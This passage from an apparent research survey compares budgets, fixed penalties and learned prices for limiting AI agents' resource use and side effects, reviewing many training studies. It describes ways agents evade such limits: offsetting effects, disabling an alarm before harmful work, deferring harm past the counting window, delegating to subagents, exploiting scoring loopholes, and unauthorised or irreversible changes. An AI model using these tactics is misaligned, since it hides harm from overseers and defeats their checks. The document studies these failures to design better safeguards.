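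Balseiro, Kroer and Kumar keep the daily price update but replace the constant target with one that changes over time. Their method guarantees about 18% for this range of lengths. One schedule that achieves this spends evenly for the first 1,000 days, then at a rate inversely proportional to the time elapsed. With a budget of 100, it uses 18 units in the first 1,000 days and spreads the other 82 over the remaining 99,000. They prove that no method can do much better as the range widens.

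The maintenance agent is an easier case because no quick job saves more than ten hours. If it plans for 1,000 days, it saves about 947 hours, and it could never save more than 1,000 hours with 100 units, however long the work lasted. Its owner can therefore plan for the shortest likely deployment and lose at most about 5%.

Another option is to limit the rate of spending instead of the total. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) does this for a service that chooses between language models without knowing how many requests will arrive. The operator sets a maximum average cost per request, and a dual update after each request keeps recent spending to that limit. The program also gives old observations less weight, so it can adapt when a provider changes its prices or a model gets worse. On 1,824 test prompts, it kept average spending within 0.4% of the target. When one of the models got worse,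 a comparison program without this control spent up to 6.9 times the target. Like any limit on an average, this one does not cap total spending.

### Who may raise a cap

A budget that the owner keeps refilling is also a limit on the rate of damage. If the owner grants 100 units every 1,000 days, the maintenance agent will have done 1,000 units of damage after 10,000 days, the same as with λ = 9 and no cap. Money budgets often work this way by design. Qin and colleagues point out that developer tools typically set their budgets for rolling or monthly periods.

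Refilling the budget on request can be worse than refilling it on a schedule. If the agent learns that the owner always says yes, it has no reason to save its budget for valuable jobs. It will work quickly whenever that brings any gain, use up 100 units every 100 days, and so do 1,000 units of damage in the original 1,000 days.

If the cap of 100 units was only the owner's rough idea of tolerable wear, a busier year is a good reason to raise it. But if the pipes will burst soon after 100 units, only new pipes or a better measurement of the old ones would justify raising it.

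Who approves the increase also matters. Weitzman compares a government agency that can change a price with a legislature that sets quantities. The price is more flexible, but the agency is more likely to give in to special interests. A manager who gets closer to their targets with every quick job is in a similar position to the agency, so whoever will have to pay for the burst pipes should decide whether to raise the cap.

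## How language-model agents behave under penalties, cut-offs and learned prices

The owner of the maintenance agent can calculate its best behaviour, but nobody can do that for a language model, so researchers train models under each kind of limit and measure what they do. Nearly all of these experiments limit resource use, because software can count tokens and steps exactly. A few penalise unwanted behaviour, but their runs are short.

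### Telling an agent its budget

Lamb and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford published the widest comparison in October 2026. They started from the 4-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, an openly available language model, and used two environments. In AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, the agent handles a user's requests by writing short programs that call the apps. In BabyAI, a grid world described in text, it finds and moves objects.

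The AppWorld agents had a budget of turns, tokens or calls to the apps, and the BabyAI agents had a budget of turns. Lamb and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of these settings and gave it a budget randomly chosen from six in each run. For the larger model in AppWorld, the budgets ranged from 10 to 29 turns. At every turn, the agent saw its total budget and how much remained.

This countdown was not enough on its own. With a budget of 36 turns, the untrained 9B and 4B models completed 37% and 19% of AppWorld tasks in time, respectively. Under token budgets, the 9B model stayed within its limit in fewer than half of its runs. Training on task success alone improved the results, but the agents still often exceeded their budgets because doing so didn't lower their scores.

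With ten turns available, agents that lost reward for exceeding their budget made about 1.9 app calls per turn, while the agent trained only on success made about one. The penalized agents generally used more turns and tokens when the budget was larger or the task was harder. They also adapted to budgets they had not seen in training and to ASTRA, a separate set of personal-assistant tasks.

### Six ways to score an overspent run

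A run in these experiments earns a task reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Each method then turns the reward and the amount spent into a training score:

- Trunc stops the run at the budget and gives the ordinary reward for whatever the agent has achieved by then.
- Gate lets the run continue, but gives 0 to any run that goes over the budget.
- Gate-Neg gives −1 to any run that goes over.
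- Linear-Cost charges for all use from the first turn. Using the whole budget costs 0.5, and using twice the budget costs 1, the maximum.
- Rate subtracts a learned price from any run that goes over, whatever the size of the excess. A dual update aims to keep overspent runs to 5% at each budget, and the price can't exceed 1.
- Dual subtracts a learned price of at most 0.5, plus a charge for the size of the excess. This charge reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the agent has spent twice its budget.

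The table shows the scores for four runs with a budget of 20 turns and the learned prices at their maximum. The last column gives each method's average gap to the best method. For each budget, Lamb and colleagues subtracted the percentage of tasks that an agent solved within that budget from the highest percentage that any of their ten methods reached. They then averaged these gaps over all the budgets in eight experiments, four for each size of model.

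| Method | Success in 16 turns | Success in 24 turns | Failure in 16 turns | Failure in 24 turns | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.6 | 2.92 |
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 3.75 |
| Gate-Neg | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Rate | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 7.46 |
| Trunc | 1 | 0 (stopped at 20) | 0 | 0 (stopped at 20) | 7.56 |

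Most of these figures come from a single training run per method. When Lamb and colleagues repeated two of the methods with different random seeds, one varied by about ten points at middling budgets and the other by a few. The 0.4-point gap between Dual and Gate is therefore much smaller than the variation between seeds. The four-point gap between Gate and Trunc is better evidence of a real difference because it is an average over eight experiments, but it could still shrink if someone repeated the whole study.

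Gate did better than Trunc, although both give all four runs in the table the same scores. They differ in which actions the training affects. The algorithm makes eight attempts at the same task with the same budget and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose the budget is 20 turns and two attempts succeed within it, so the average is 0.25. The other six each score 0.25 below average, and training makes all of their actions less likely. Under Gate, an attempt that lasts 30 turns includes ten past the budget, and training discourages those too. Trunc ends the attempt at the budget, so the agent learns nothing about what to do after the limit, and its perfect compliance during training is no evidence that it has learned to stop. Trunc does take less compute to train, because it skips the extra turns.

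When nothing outside the agent enforced the limit, Gate-Neg generally kept agents within their budgets most often. Suppose an agent close to its limit can either give up and score 0 or carry on, with probability p of finishing within the limit and otherwise going over. Under Gate, carrying on is worth p, so the agent should always try. Under Gate-Neg, it is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so the agent should give up unless its chance of finishing is better than even. Lamb and colleagues suspect that this hesitation near the limit is why Gate-Neg solved fewer tasks. The hesitation wastes work if a meter will stop the agent anyway, but it may justify losing six points if nothing will stop the agent and an overrun does real damage.

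Rate compares attempts within each group, so the agent learns nothing when they all score the same. This can happen when a budget is very tight. If all eight attempts fail and go over it, Rate subtracts the same price from each, and raising the price doesn't help. Dual also subtracts an amount that grows with the overspend, such as 0.05 for an attempt 10% over and 0.3 for one 60% over. The agent can then learn to overspend by less, and eventually some attempts will come in under the budget.

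A method that used only the size charge, without the learned price, came last of the ten, 14.01 points behind the best on average. Under this charge, a success at twice the budget still scores 0.5, so the agent scores higher by succeeding over budget than by failing within it.

None of the methods made agents comply every time. Rate and Dual can also miss their 5% target, because Lamb and colleagues capped the learned prices so that a success that went over budget would never score lower than a failure that stayed within it. They conclude that a strict budget still needs an outside cutoff. Training can make the agent plan well enough that the cutoff rarely matters.

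### Limits pooled over several budgets

Rate and Dual learn a separate price for each of the six budgets. Lamb and colleagues separate the limits to stop the agent offsetting violations of a tight budget with good behaviour on generous ones. With a single price and a single limit, such as "at most 5% of all runs may go over", an agent could break the tightest budget in 30% of runs and never break the other five, which averages out at 5% if the budgets are equally common.

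The same thing would happen with two maintenance agents that share one learned price. Suppose a fragile building can take 50 units of wear and a sturdy one can take 150. If the owner sets a pooled limit of 200, the price settles at 9 and each building gets 100 units of wear. The total meets the limit, but the fragile building gets twice the wear it can take.

Separate limits still allow some offsetting. Lamb and colleagues measure the 5% over all tasks at a given budget, so an agent could meet the target by always exceeding the budget on the hardest 5% of tasks and never on the rest. An owner who cares about a particular kind of job would need a separate limit for it.

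### A learned price for long answers

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, compared a learned price with fixed ones. To get language models to solve mathematics problems with shorter answers, they set a target average token count and used a dual update to find the price.

The textbook version of this method failed at first. It subtracts λ × (length − B)/B from the score, where B is the target length, so an answer shorter than B earns a bonus. With λ = 0.3 and B = 1,000, a wrong answer of ten tokens scores about 0.3, while one of 1,000 tokens scores 0. The model can therefore raise its score by shortening answers that were already short enough. In one test, accuracy during training fell from 40% to 8% and the average answer shrank to fewer than ten tokens. The model later recovered, but Liu and colleagues considered such swings too risky for training large models.

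They solved this by penalizing only the tokens above the target. A wrong answer of 900 tokens then scores the same as a wrong answer of ten, so giving up early doesn't raise the score. They also capped λ at B/(L − B), where L is the longest answer allowed in training. With B = 1,000 and L = 4,000, the cap is 1/3. A correct answer of 4,000 tokens then loses at most 1 point, so its score can't fall below that of a short wrong answer.

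With this change, the method solves a slightly different problem. Under a limit on the average, the best plan is to write long answers to hard problems and offset them with short answers to easy ones. The new penalty applies to the long answers but gives no credit for the short ones. Liu and colleagues prove that this lowers accuracy by at most B/L, or 25 percentage points in the example, and say that the real loss is usually much smaller.

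They then trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with a target of 1,000 tokens, using either their learned price or one of three fixed weights. The table shows the results, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Correct answers | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| Task reward only | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| Fixed weight of 0.001 | 46.8% | 3,396 |
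| Fixed weight of 0.01 | 45.6% | 2,897 |
| Fixed weight of 0.05 | 41.5% | 1,528 |
| Learned price | 47.1% | 1,643 |

With the learned price, answers were nearly as short as with the heaviest fixed weight, and accuracy was 5.5 points higher. Only three fixed weights were tested, so one between 0.01 and 0.05 might have done better, but it would have had to beat both of those to match the learned price.

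In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final learned price should lead to the same policy, but in practice the timing of the penalty during training also matters. A fixed weight penalizes long answers from the first step, while a learned price rises only after the model's answers are too long and falls again once they are shorter. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a learned price is easier to train with, but weaker evidence about how a perfectly trained model would behave under either.

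Liu and colleagues also varied the step size of the dual update from 0.001 to 0.01, with a target of 1,500 tokens. Accuracy stayed between 47.6% and 48.3%, and average length stayed between 2,055 and 2,123 tokens. This agrees with Ramirez and colleagues' finding that a badly chosen step size does less harm than a badly chosen weight.

The learned price didn't hold answers to the target length in the final tests, however. The average stayed near 1,000 tokens during training but was 1,643 on the test problems, with 1,049 on a standard set and 2,665 on a set of hard competition problems. A target of 2,000 tokens gave an average of 2,462. Training cut answers off at about 4,000 tokens and testing allowed up to 32,000, so a few very long answers may account for part of the excess. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, came much closer, averaging 1,096 tokens for a target of 1,000. Its accuracy was 52.2%,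 compared with 55.0% for the same model trained on task reward alone, which used 2,042 tokens.

In the first of these cases, an owner who relied on the training average to protect a building would have exceeded the limit by 64%. The learned price had settled at the right level for the training problems, but nothing adjusted it when the problems got harder.

### Changing the pressure during training

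Other researchers change the budget as training goes on. *BudgetThinker* (2025) trains a model on a series of token budgets, each tighter than the last, because complete answers are harder to write in fewer tokens. Training ends with a stage that mixes all the budgets, so that the model doesn't forget how to use a large one.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Any Budget*, trained a search agent in two phases. In the first, the agent saw its remaining budget and followed prompts that guided its spending, while the trainers steadily reduced the budget. In the second, they removed the guidance and varied the budget. The reward combined accuracy with low spending, and low spending counted for more on questions the agent usually answered correctly. The agent did better than the alternatives at every budget size on seven question sets, and coped with budgets outside its training range.

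Giving economy less weight on difficult questions addresses a common problem, which is that a penalty applied before an agent has learned the task can teach it to avoid the tools it needs. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong early penalties on tool calls can discourage exploration, and that a small fixed cap can cut off valid work on problems that need many steps. Both warnings suggest letting the agent become competent before tightening the limit, which a learned price starting from zero does automatically.

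*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on the training of a language model, describes a length penalty with no fixed target. The model attempts each prompt several times. If enough attempts succeed, the trainers take a chosen percentile of the successful attempts' lengths as a reference and deduct reward from successes that are much longer. Hard prompts, where few attempts succeed, have no penalty. The trainers found that this curbed the growth in length and helped the model on new tasks. But the reference moves with the model, so if every answer gets longer, the penalty permits longer answers. It can therefore trim waste but can't serve as a budget.

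### When the agent learns only what to avoid

Language-model agents can also become paralyzed, as SafeLife's agents did under a heavy penalty weight. *RLVP* (2026) studies penalties for rule violations that software can check during a run. When agents received the penalty but no reward for finishing the task, success fell to zero in every repeat of the experiment. An agent that only loses points will learn to do nothing, because doing nothing breaks no rules.

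*RLVP* recommends keeping the task reward as the main signal and penalizing only what the agent does, not what it fails to do. It also recommends giving a credit for the correct behaviour that corresponds to each violation. A maintenance agent might lose a point for replacing a part without asking and gain one for asking first. The credit has no effect if the agent never asks, so the trainers include a few scripted examples of an agent asking. Without the credit and the examples, the training didn't reliably produce agents that were both successful and well behaved.

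A related experiment suggests that most of the benefit of training may come from examples of good behaviour. *Small agents should know what their tools do* trained small models to use office tools, with examples of the wrong action at the point where an agent might take it. Two of the training methods were meant to make the wrong action less likely and a third contrasted it with the right action, but none beat a control group that just trained longer on good examples. The habit of asking before a destructive action also carried over poorly to unfamiliar tools, because the models had learned to associate it with the names of the tools they knew.

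Making a penalty heavier may not change what the agent is trying to achieve. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tested models in environments with exploitable loopholes in their scoring rules. For example, the rules might deduct 10 points if a platform removes the agent's content and 100 if it suspends the account. Multiplying these deductions by factors from 0 to 20 narrowed or slowed the search for loopholes, but the models kept pursuing the same objective. In this setting, the agent treats a penalty as a deduction to weigh against the reward, and looks for a way to reach the same objective with a smaller one.

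### Adjusting a price on harm while the agent works

Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) comes closest to testing a learned price on side effects. It adapts attainable utility preservation to language models and keeps adjusting the penalty weight during use.

One penalty method was tested on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games that labels choices involving stealing, deception, betrayal and other ethical violations. At each step, the agent has about five possible actions. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores how useful each action is, from 0 to 10. Five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, score the same actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The action with the fewest violations is the baseline, which stands in for doing nothing. An action's penalty is the sum of the differences between its five scores and the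 baseline's, and the agent picks the action with the highest usefulness − λ × penalty. If an action has a usefulness of 8 and a penalty of 10, and the baseline has a usefulness of 5, the agent prefers the action to the baseline only when λ is below 0.3.

The weight λ starts at 0 and changes after every step. With a target of one violation in ten steps, λ rises by 0.09 after a violation and falls by 0.01 after a clean step. A violation counts only if the agent could have avoided it. The table shows the results for one of the two games, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps.

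| Target violation rate | Actual violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the baseline | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rate followed the target fairly closely. At a target of 15%, the agent committed about 40% fewer violations than it did without a penalty and earned about the same reward. Overman and Bayati think the reward stayed about the same because ethical choices in the game often earn good rewards. At stricter targets, the agent earned noticeably less reward.

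They also prove a limit on the number of violations that holds whatever situations the agent meets. Suppose the target is 5%, the step size is 0.1, λ starts at 0, and a λ of 0.8 is always enough to make the agent choose the baseline. The agent can then commit at most nine violations beyond 5% of its steps. That allows 509 violations in 10,000 steps and 14 in 100 steps, and the latter limit is too loose to explain the good result above. If violations take up to 100 steps to detect, the agent can commit another 100 before λ adjusts.

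The method therefore controls the rate of harm, but as with any limit on an average, total harm still grows with the length of the deployment. Overman and Bayati add that the method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, since λ rises only after something has gone wrong. Their game experiment did not include a cap on total harm or any fixed weight other than zero.

### Resource budgets are not harm budgets

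In all the experiments with budgets, the budget resets after a short time. Lamb and colleagues stopped every run after at most 50 turns and gave the next run a new budget. *LACONIC* limits the average length of single answers, and *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) studies a hard spending limit for paid tools, applied to one user request at a time. An agent in these experiments never has to decide whether to save some of its budget for next month.

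These budgets also count the wrong thing for an owner who worries about side effects, because they cover only turns, tokens or calls. AppWorld's tests do check for changes the user didn't ask for, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do*, so a stray deletion can turn a successful run into a failure. But a budget on turns may even encourage side effects. In their general instructions, Lamb and colleagues told the agent to write small pieces of code and make sure everything worked before doing anything irreversible. In their instructions for the turn budget, they told it to combine as many calls as it could. In one training run, an agent with two of its 15 turns left put several deletions into a single piece of code. The task may well have called for all of them, but an agent that deletes in batches has fewer chances to notice a mistake. Lamb and colleagues don't report whether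 tighter budgets led to more unrequested changes.

Other researchers have measured side effects without any budget or price. *Task Success Is Not Enough* found large differences between models with similar success rates. GPT-5.4 achieved the user's goal in 88.1% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 87.6%, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. Across all 11 models, the rate of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%. Suppose those rates held for 1,000 similar jobs and the budget allowed 100 jobs with unauthorised changes. The model with the lowest rate would use about 55 of the 100, while the model with the highest rate would use up all 100 after about 390 jobs. Ordinary work has fewer traps, so it would use up the budget more slowly.

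The models' behaviour depended more on the kind of request than on the kind of model. When a request was ambiguous, the models made a change without asking in 38.8% of runs, despite instructions to ask. They also overstepped about twice as often with linked records, such as a series of meetings, as with standalone ones. About half of the runs with an unauthorised change had effects outside the organisation, such as an email to a customer, which cannot be taken back.

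*Task Success Is Not Enough* also tested instructing the agents to confirm before they acted, on 115 of the tasks. This cut unauthorised changes by 52–71% in three models, but they achieved 13–17 percentage points fewer of the users' goals. A budget could reduce this trade-off by requiring confirmation only after the agent had used up its allowance, though the paper didn't test this.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* cites two more measurements. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested agents on simulated email, calendars and documents, and found unsafe actions in 7–33% of runs, even when the agents had all the extra skills and prompts meant to help them work. In a study by Li (2026), leading models repeated an action in 56–74% of runs when the result of the first attempt was delayed or the request arrived twice. An agent that works for months will meet many such delays, and each may cause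 a duplicate order or message.

### Agents that run for weeks

No published experiment appears to compare a cap, a fixed penalty and a learned price on an agent's side effects over weeks or months. Singh and colleagues compared versions of all three in a survival game, but measured violations within a single game. *Emergence World* (2026), which describes a platform for testing groups of agents over long periods, says that the main questions about agents running for weeks to months are largely open because the usual tests are too short for them to arise. It lists several safeguards that sound plausible, including automated review and software that blocks certain actions, but notes that nobody has tested them over such periods.

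The available evidence on longer runs consists mostly of incidents. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers prompted two agents to relay each other's messages, and the agents kept the conversation going for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens. That is fewer than 7,000 tokens a day, so a daily limit would have had to be very low to stop it, but a limit on the conversation's total tokens would have ended it eventually. The agents also set themselves new goals during the conversation. In response to routine requests, agents in the same study started background processes with no stopping condition, which would keep using resources after the request was complete.

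Long-running agents can also lose track of what they have done. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) measures how agents become less reliable as their memories grow and the software condenses them. After months on a project, an agent may lose details it seldom uses, and one that has behaved well for weeks can get worse after a single round of condensing. The study doesn't measure side effects, but a lifetime budget also depends on memory. If the maintenance agent records its 60 quick jobs only in its own notes, condensing the notes could erase that record, and the agent might start again from 100. A program outside the agent should therefore keep the count and show it to the agent each morning.

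## Whether the quantity being counted can be trusted

A program outside the agent can count accurately but measure the wrong quantity. Penalty weights and lifetime budgets both act on the recorded cost, so the choice of what to measure may matter more than the choice between them. SafeLife supports this view, as its agents destroyed new growth because of what the penalty counted.

Suppose the maintenance agent has a second way of working quickly, which wears the wiring instead of the pipes, and the owner counts only wear on the pipes. With a penalty weight of 9 or a budget of 100, the agent works this way on all 1,000 days and gains about 5,000 hours, while the owner counts no wear. No other weight or budget would change this.

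If the count is accurate, the choice of limit matters a great deal, as it did when the work lasted 10,000 days instead of 1,000.

A budget and a penalty also behave differently when the count is too high. Suppose the pipes rust by 0.2 units a day whatever the agent does, and the owner's sensors include the rust. A penalty weight of 9 then takes 1.8 hours off the agent's score every day, but the agent behaves as before because it can't avoid the loss. A budget of 100 units runs out by day 500 even if the agent has always worked carefully. So the choice of measure matters more than the choice of limit when the count leaves out a harm, but not for every kind of error.

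### Compared with what?

To leave the rust out of the count, the owner must choose a baseline to compare the pipes with. The simplest is the state of the world when the agent started work. Krakovna and colleagues show the problem with this baseline in a grid world based on a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square, which it can reach just as quickly without touching the dish. The agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid a penalty, because nothing can restore the starting state once the customer has eaten. The maintenance agent would have a similar reason to drain the pipes to stop them rusting.

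The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that doing nothing isn't always safe. If an agent takes over a moving car on a highway, doing nothing probably leads to a crash, so a crash would count as no change. Experts could write a safe default policy to compare against instead, but this takes time and isn't always possible.

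Lindner and colleagues also worry about chaotic environments, where small actions can have large effects. If moving around alters next month's weather, almost any action will lead to a future very different from the baseline. A heavy penalty then stops the agent from acting at all, and a penalty light enough to let it act may not deter serious harm. Better prediction makes this worse, because the agent foresees more of the differences. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over all outside disturbances, instead of comparing two particular futures, but in 2021 they knew of no working version.

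### Undoing an effect to cancel its cost

The inaction baseline also gives agents a reason to undo their own good work, a behavior called *offsetting*. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase is intact. It takes the vase off the belt, collects the reward and then puts the vase back.

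The stepwise baseline removes this incentive by comparing the world only with what would have happened without the agent's last action. It penalizes each change once, and reversing the change does not reduce the total. But this also gives the agent no reason to undo its own side effects. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline and a forecast of later effects, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty.

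If a total can fall, an agent can get around any limit on it by offsetting. Suppose the owner subtracts one unit from the count whenever the agent repairs a pipe, and the agent learns that a coat of paint passes for a repair. It can work quickly every day and paint over the damage, so its total never rises above 1. A penalty term with a weight of 9 fails too, because each coat of paint cancels the penalty for the damage. If the total can't fall, a budget stops the agent after 100 quick jobs, even if it paints over the damage. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 post in which Turner set out the impact budget, proves that no later action can reduce the penalties already incurred, because they are sums of absolute values.

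Lindner and colleagues propose a rule that would allow the agent to close the door but not to put the vase back. The rule would use a map of cause and effect to find the consequences of completing the task, and would forbid the agent from undoing those consequences but no others. It needs such a map and a task with a clear end point, and how to extend it to tasks that earn reward continuously remains an open question.

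### Preparing in advance to hide a later cost

An agent can make its future impact look smaller even if the running total can't fall. Turner's post describes an agent that expects its plan to provoke a strong human reaction, which would count towards its impact, and takes steps beforehand to prevent the reaction. The maintenance agent might disconnect a leak alarm before it starts working quickly. Suppose disconnecting the alarm adds 5 units to the total and every quick job afterwards adds none. The agent loses 45 hours under a penalty with a weight of 9, or uses 5 units under a budget. In either case, it can then gain about 5,000 hours.

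Both limits fail because the preparation counts little against them and helps the agent repeatedly. The owner could deny the agent access to the alarm, or forbid any change to it under a separate rule.

### Delaying harm past the end of the account

The maintenance agent could also repair each leak with a cheap seal that lasts just over 1,000 days. If the owner stops counting side effects on day 1,000, the agent has used none of its budget, and the building floods soon after. Turner calls this *impact shunting* and lists a related flaw in the impact budget. As the end of an epoch approaches, the penalty captures less and less of an action's long-term impact, so an agent might wait until late in the epoch to do something drastic.

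A penalty weight has the same gap if scoring stops on day 1,000. Without an end date, the flood would eventually lower the agent's score, although a discount factor would shrink the penalty. The owner could instead penalize predicted damage when the agent fits the seal, which works only if the prediction is good. Turner also suggested committing in advance to shut down any agent that does nothing for a long time and then resumes work, but wasn't sure how far to trust this deterrent.

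### Having another agent cause the harm

If the owner counts only jobs the maintenance agent does itself, the agent can hire a contractor to do them quickly. A penalty weight and a budget both fail, because the agent's own count is zero. Some impact measures have a subtler version of this problem. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* explains that when a penalty depends on what an agent could do in future, the agent can build a second agent, then lower the penalty by restricting its own future actions while the second agent carries on with fewer restrictions.

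Counting all wear in the building, whoever causes it, would close the gap, but it would also give the agent a reason to keep plumbers and tenants away from the pipes, just as the other agent removed the sushi. The owner could instead count the agent's own work and any work it commissions, if the records show who ordered each job.

### Effects too small to register

Suppose a gauge measures the wear from each day's work but ignores anything below half a unit. If the agent does one gentler quick job a day, causing 0.4 units of wear each time, the gauge never registers it. After 1,000 such jobs the pipes have 400 units of wear but the recorded total is zero, so neither a penalty weight nor a budget has had any effect.

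If each step is recorded exactly, splitting work into smaller steps doesn't evade the penalty. Turner's post shows that it can only raise the total or leave it unchanged. Wear goes uncounted because each day's figure is rounded down to zero. A gauge that compared the pipes with their condition on day one would register wear after the second job. The stepwise baseline therefore prevents interference and offsetting well but is poor at catching slow accumulation, so an owner who uses it daily should also periodically check the pipes against their original condition, allowing for ordinary rust.

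### Turner's check on intentions

Turner proposed a single defence against several of these tricks, called *intent verification*. An agent doing its job should take only actions that help with the task. The check compares how well the agent could do its task after an action with how well it could do it after doing nothing, and adds a prohibitive penalty if the action brings no improvement. For example, an agent mending a boiler would be penalised for disconnecting a leak alarm, because that doesn't help with the repair.

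The check needs to examine small steps. If "mend the boiler" counts as one action, the check can miss the agent disconnecting the alarm along the way. For such cases, Turner suggested letting the agent follow the plan that best achieves its goal and stopping it when the impact becomes too high.

Readers of the post raised several objections:

- A cautious plan includes steps that hold the agent back, such as declining to make a second paperclip. The check may not be able to tell these from steps that dodge a penalty. Turner replied that it compares each step with doing nothing, not with the best possible step, so many cautious steps would pass.
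- The check assumes that the agent will pursue its goal as effectively as possible after each step, which may mean seizing resources first. The first of five steps towards making a paperclip could then look useless, because the agent would abandon the paperclip to seize resources.
- If the agent could do the job equally well tomorrow, starting today brings no improvement. In a fully predictable world the agent would wait until the last possible moment, which is when Turner's penalty captures the least long-term impact. Turner agreed about the waiting but didn't expect such situations to be common.

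Turner acknowledged that the check might be too strict but preferred that to one that was too lax. Even a perfect check would catch only tricks. It would pass a quick job that scrapes the pipes, because working that way does help the agent finish.

A later version of attainable utility preservation measures the agent's ability to pursue its own goal instead of a set of extra goals. This makes it harder to hide a gain in power, because the agent can't become better at its goal without raising the measure. But the agent can still evade the penalty by building a second agent that restricts the first.

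### Different harms with the same cost

Lindner and colleagues also object that most impact measures record the size of a change but not whether it is bad. They imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. Suppose one reaction produces 10 kilograms of oxygen per batch, another produces 2 kilograms of poison, and both have the same output. At any penalty weight, the system chooses the reaction that produces poison. With a budget of 1,000 kilograms, it can run 500 poisonous batches but only 100 harmless ones. The measure also discourages good side effects, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air at no extra cost.

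The designer could give each substance its own cost, but would then have to list the things that matter, and impact measures were supposed to make such a list unnecessary. Lindner and colleagues suggest having the agent ask the designer for guidance when the impact score is high, instead of subtracting the score from the reward.

They also share Armstrong and Levinstein's worry that a designer who lowers the penalty weight step by step might skip the useful range. TurnTrout's buffer theorem resolves that worry only where catastrophes have far more impact than reasonable plans. Overman and Bayati avoid the manual search by adjusting the weight during use. In a second experiment on modified software-repair tasks, weaker overseers used this method to restrain a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent.

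But Overman and Bayati's guarantee assumes that the baseline action is safe. It also assumes that somebody observes the violations, since the weight never rises if nobody checks the wiring.

### When the objective leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies how much harm can result when an objective omits something a person values. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world and would like more of each, but resources are limited, so gains in one attribute eventually require losses in another. A robot maximises an objective that covers only some of the attributes.

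Their example is a website whose overall value is the sum of its advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100, and none can fall below zero. Suppose revenue and quality start at 3 and diversity and well-being at 6, for a total of 18. An algorithm that maximises only revenue and quality might first improve the site, reaching a total of 20 when all four are at 5. If it continues, revenue and quality rise to about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being fall to zero, and the total drops to about 14.1.

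Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the final value can be as low as you like under three conditions:

- The robot keeps going until its objective is as high as it can be, or rises without limit.
- Pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (The formal condition is that the feasible states above any given level of value form a compact set.)
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

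The result doesn't show that every incomplete objective is disastrous. The website's loss is limited because no attribute can fall below zero, and an algorithm that stopped at 20 would have helped.

A hard cap on something easy to count can therefore limit harms nobody listed. If the owner caps quick jobs of every kind at 100, the wiring goes through at most 100 quick jobs, even though nobody measures its wear. A penalty on every quick job doesn't guarantee such a limit, because the agent will keep doing them as long as each one gains it more than the penalty takes away.

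Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep all the omitted attributes constant, so that every gain in its objective is a real gain. Impact measures attempt something similar, but this is difficult when the attributes are numerous and unknown. The second is for the person to revise the objective regularly. In the worst case this guarantees nothing, because the robot could do enormous damage for a tiny gain before the first revision. It works if the robot never wastes resources, the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and the objective always covers what currently matters most. The maintenance agent's owner could inspect the whole building every 100 days and add wiring to the count when it starts to wear.

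### Irreversible harm

Suppose the maintenance agent can also delete the building's archive of plans, and the owner counts this as one unit, the same as a scratched pipe. A budget of 100 allows the deletion, and so does a weight of 9 if the deletion saves more than nine hours. Counting the archive as 101 units would rule out deletion under the hard budget. Under the weight, the penalty would rise to 909 hours, but the agent could still delete the archive if doing so saved more time than that. In both cases, somebody has to think of the archive in advance.

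Some measures can't distinguish small losses from large ones. Krakovna and colleagues tested an older measure, *unreachability*, which depends only on how hard it is to return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum as soon as anything is beyond repair, so breaking one vase gets the same penalty as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability counts how many states the agent has made unreachable, so breaking a hundred vases gets a larger penalty than breaking one. But it doesn't account for how much people value each state, so destroying a vase and destroying an archive could still get the same penalty.

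An outright ban on irreversible changes would be too strict, because even making an omelette requires breaking eggs. Several recent systems for language-model agents instead sort actions by whether anyone can undo them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates actions that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those the agent can only compensate for, and those with no compensation. If 95% of the actions in a task are reversible, 1,000 actions will include an average of at least 50 that nobody can undo exactly. The only way to reduce the unavoidable loss from these actions is to change the tools or the workflow, for example by leaving irreversible steps until later.

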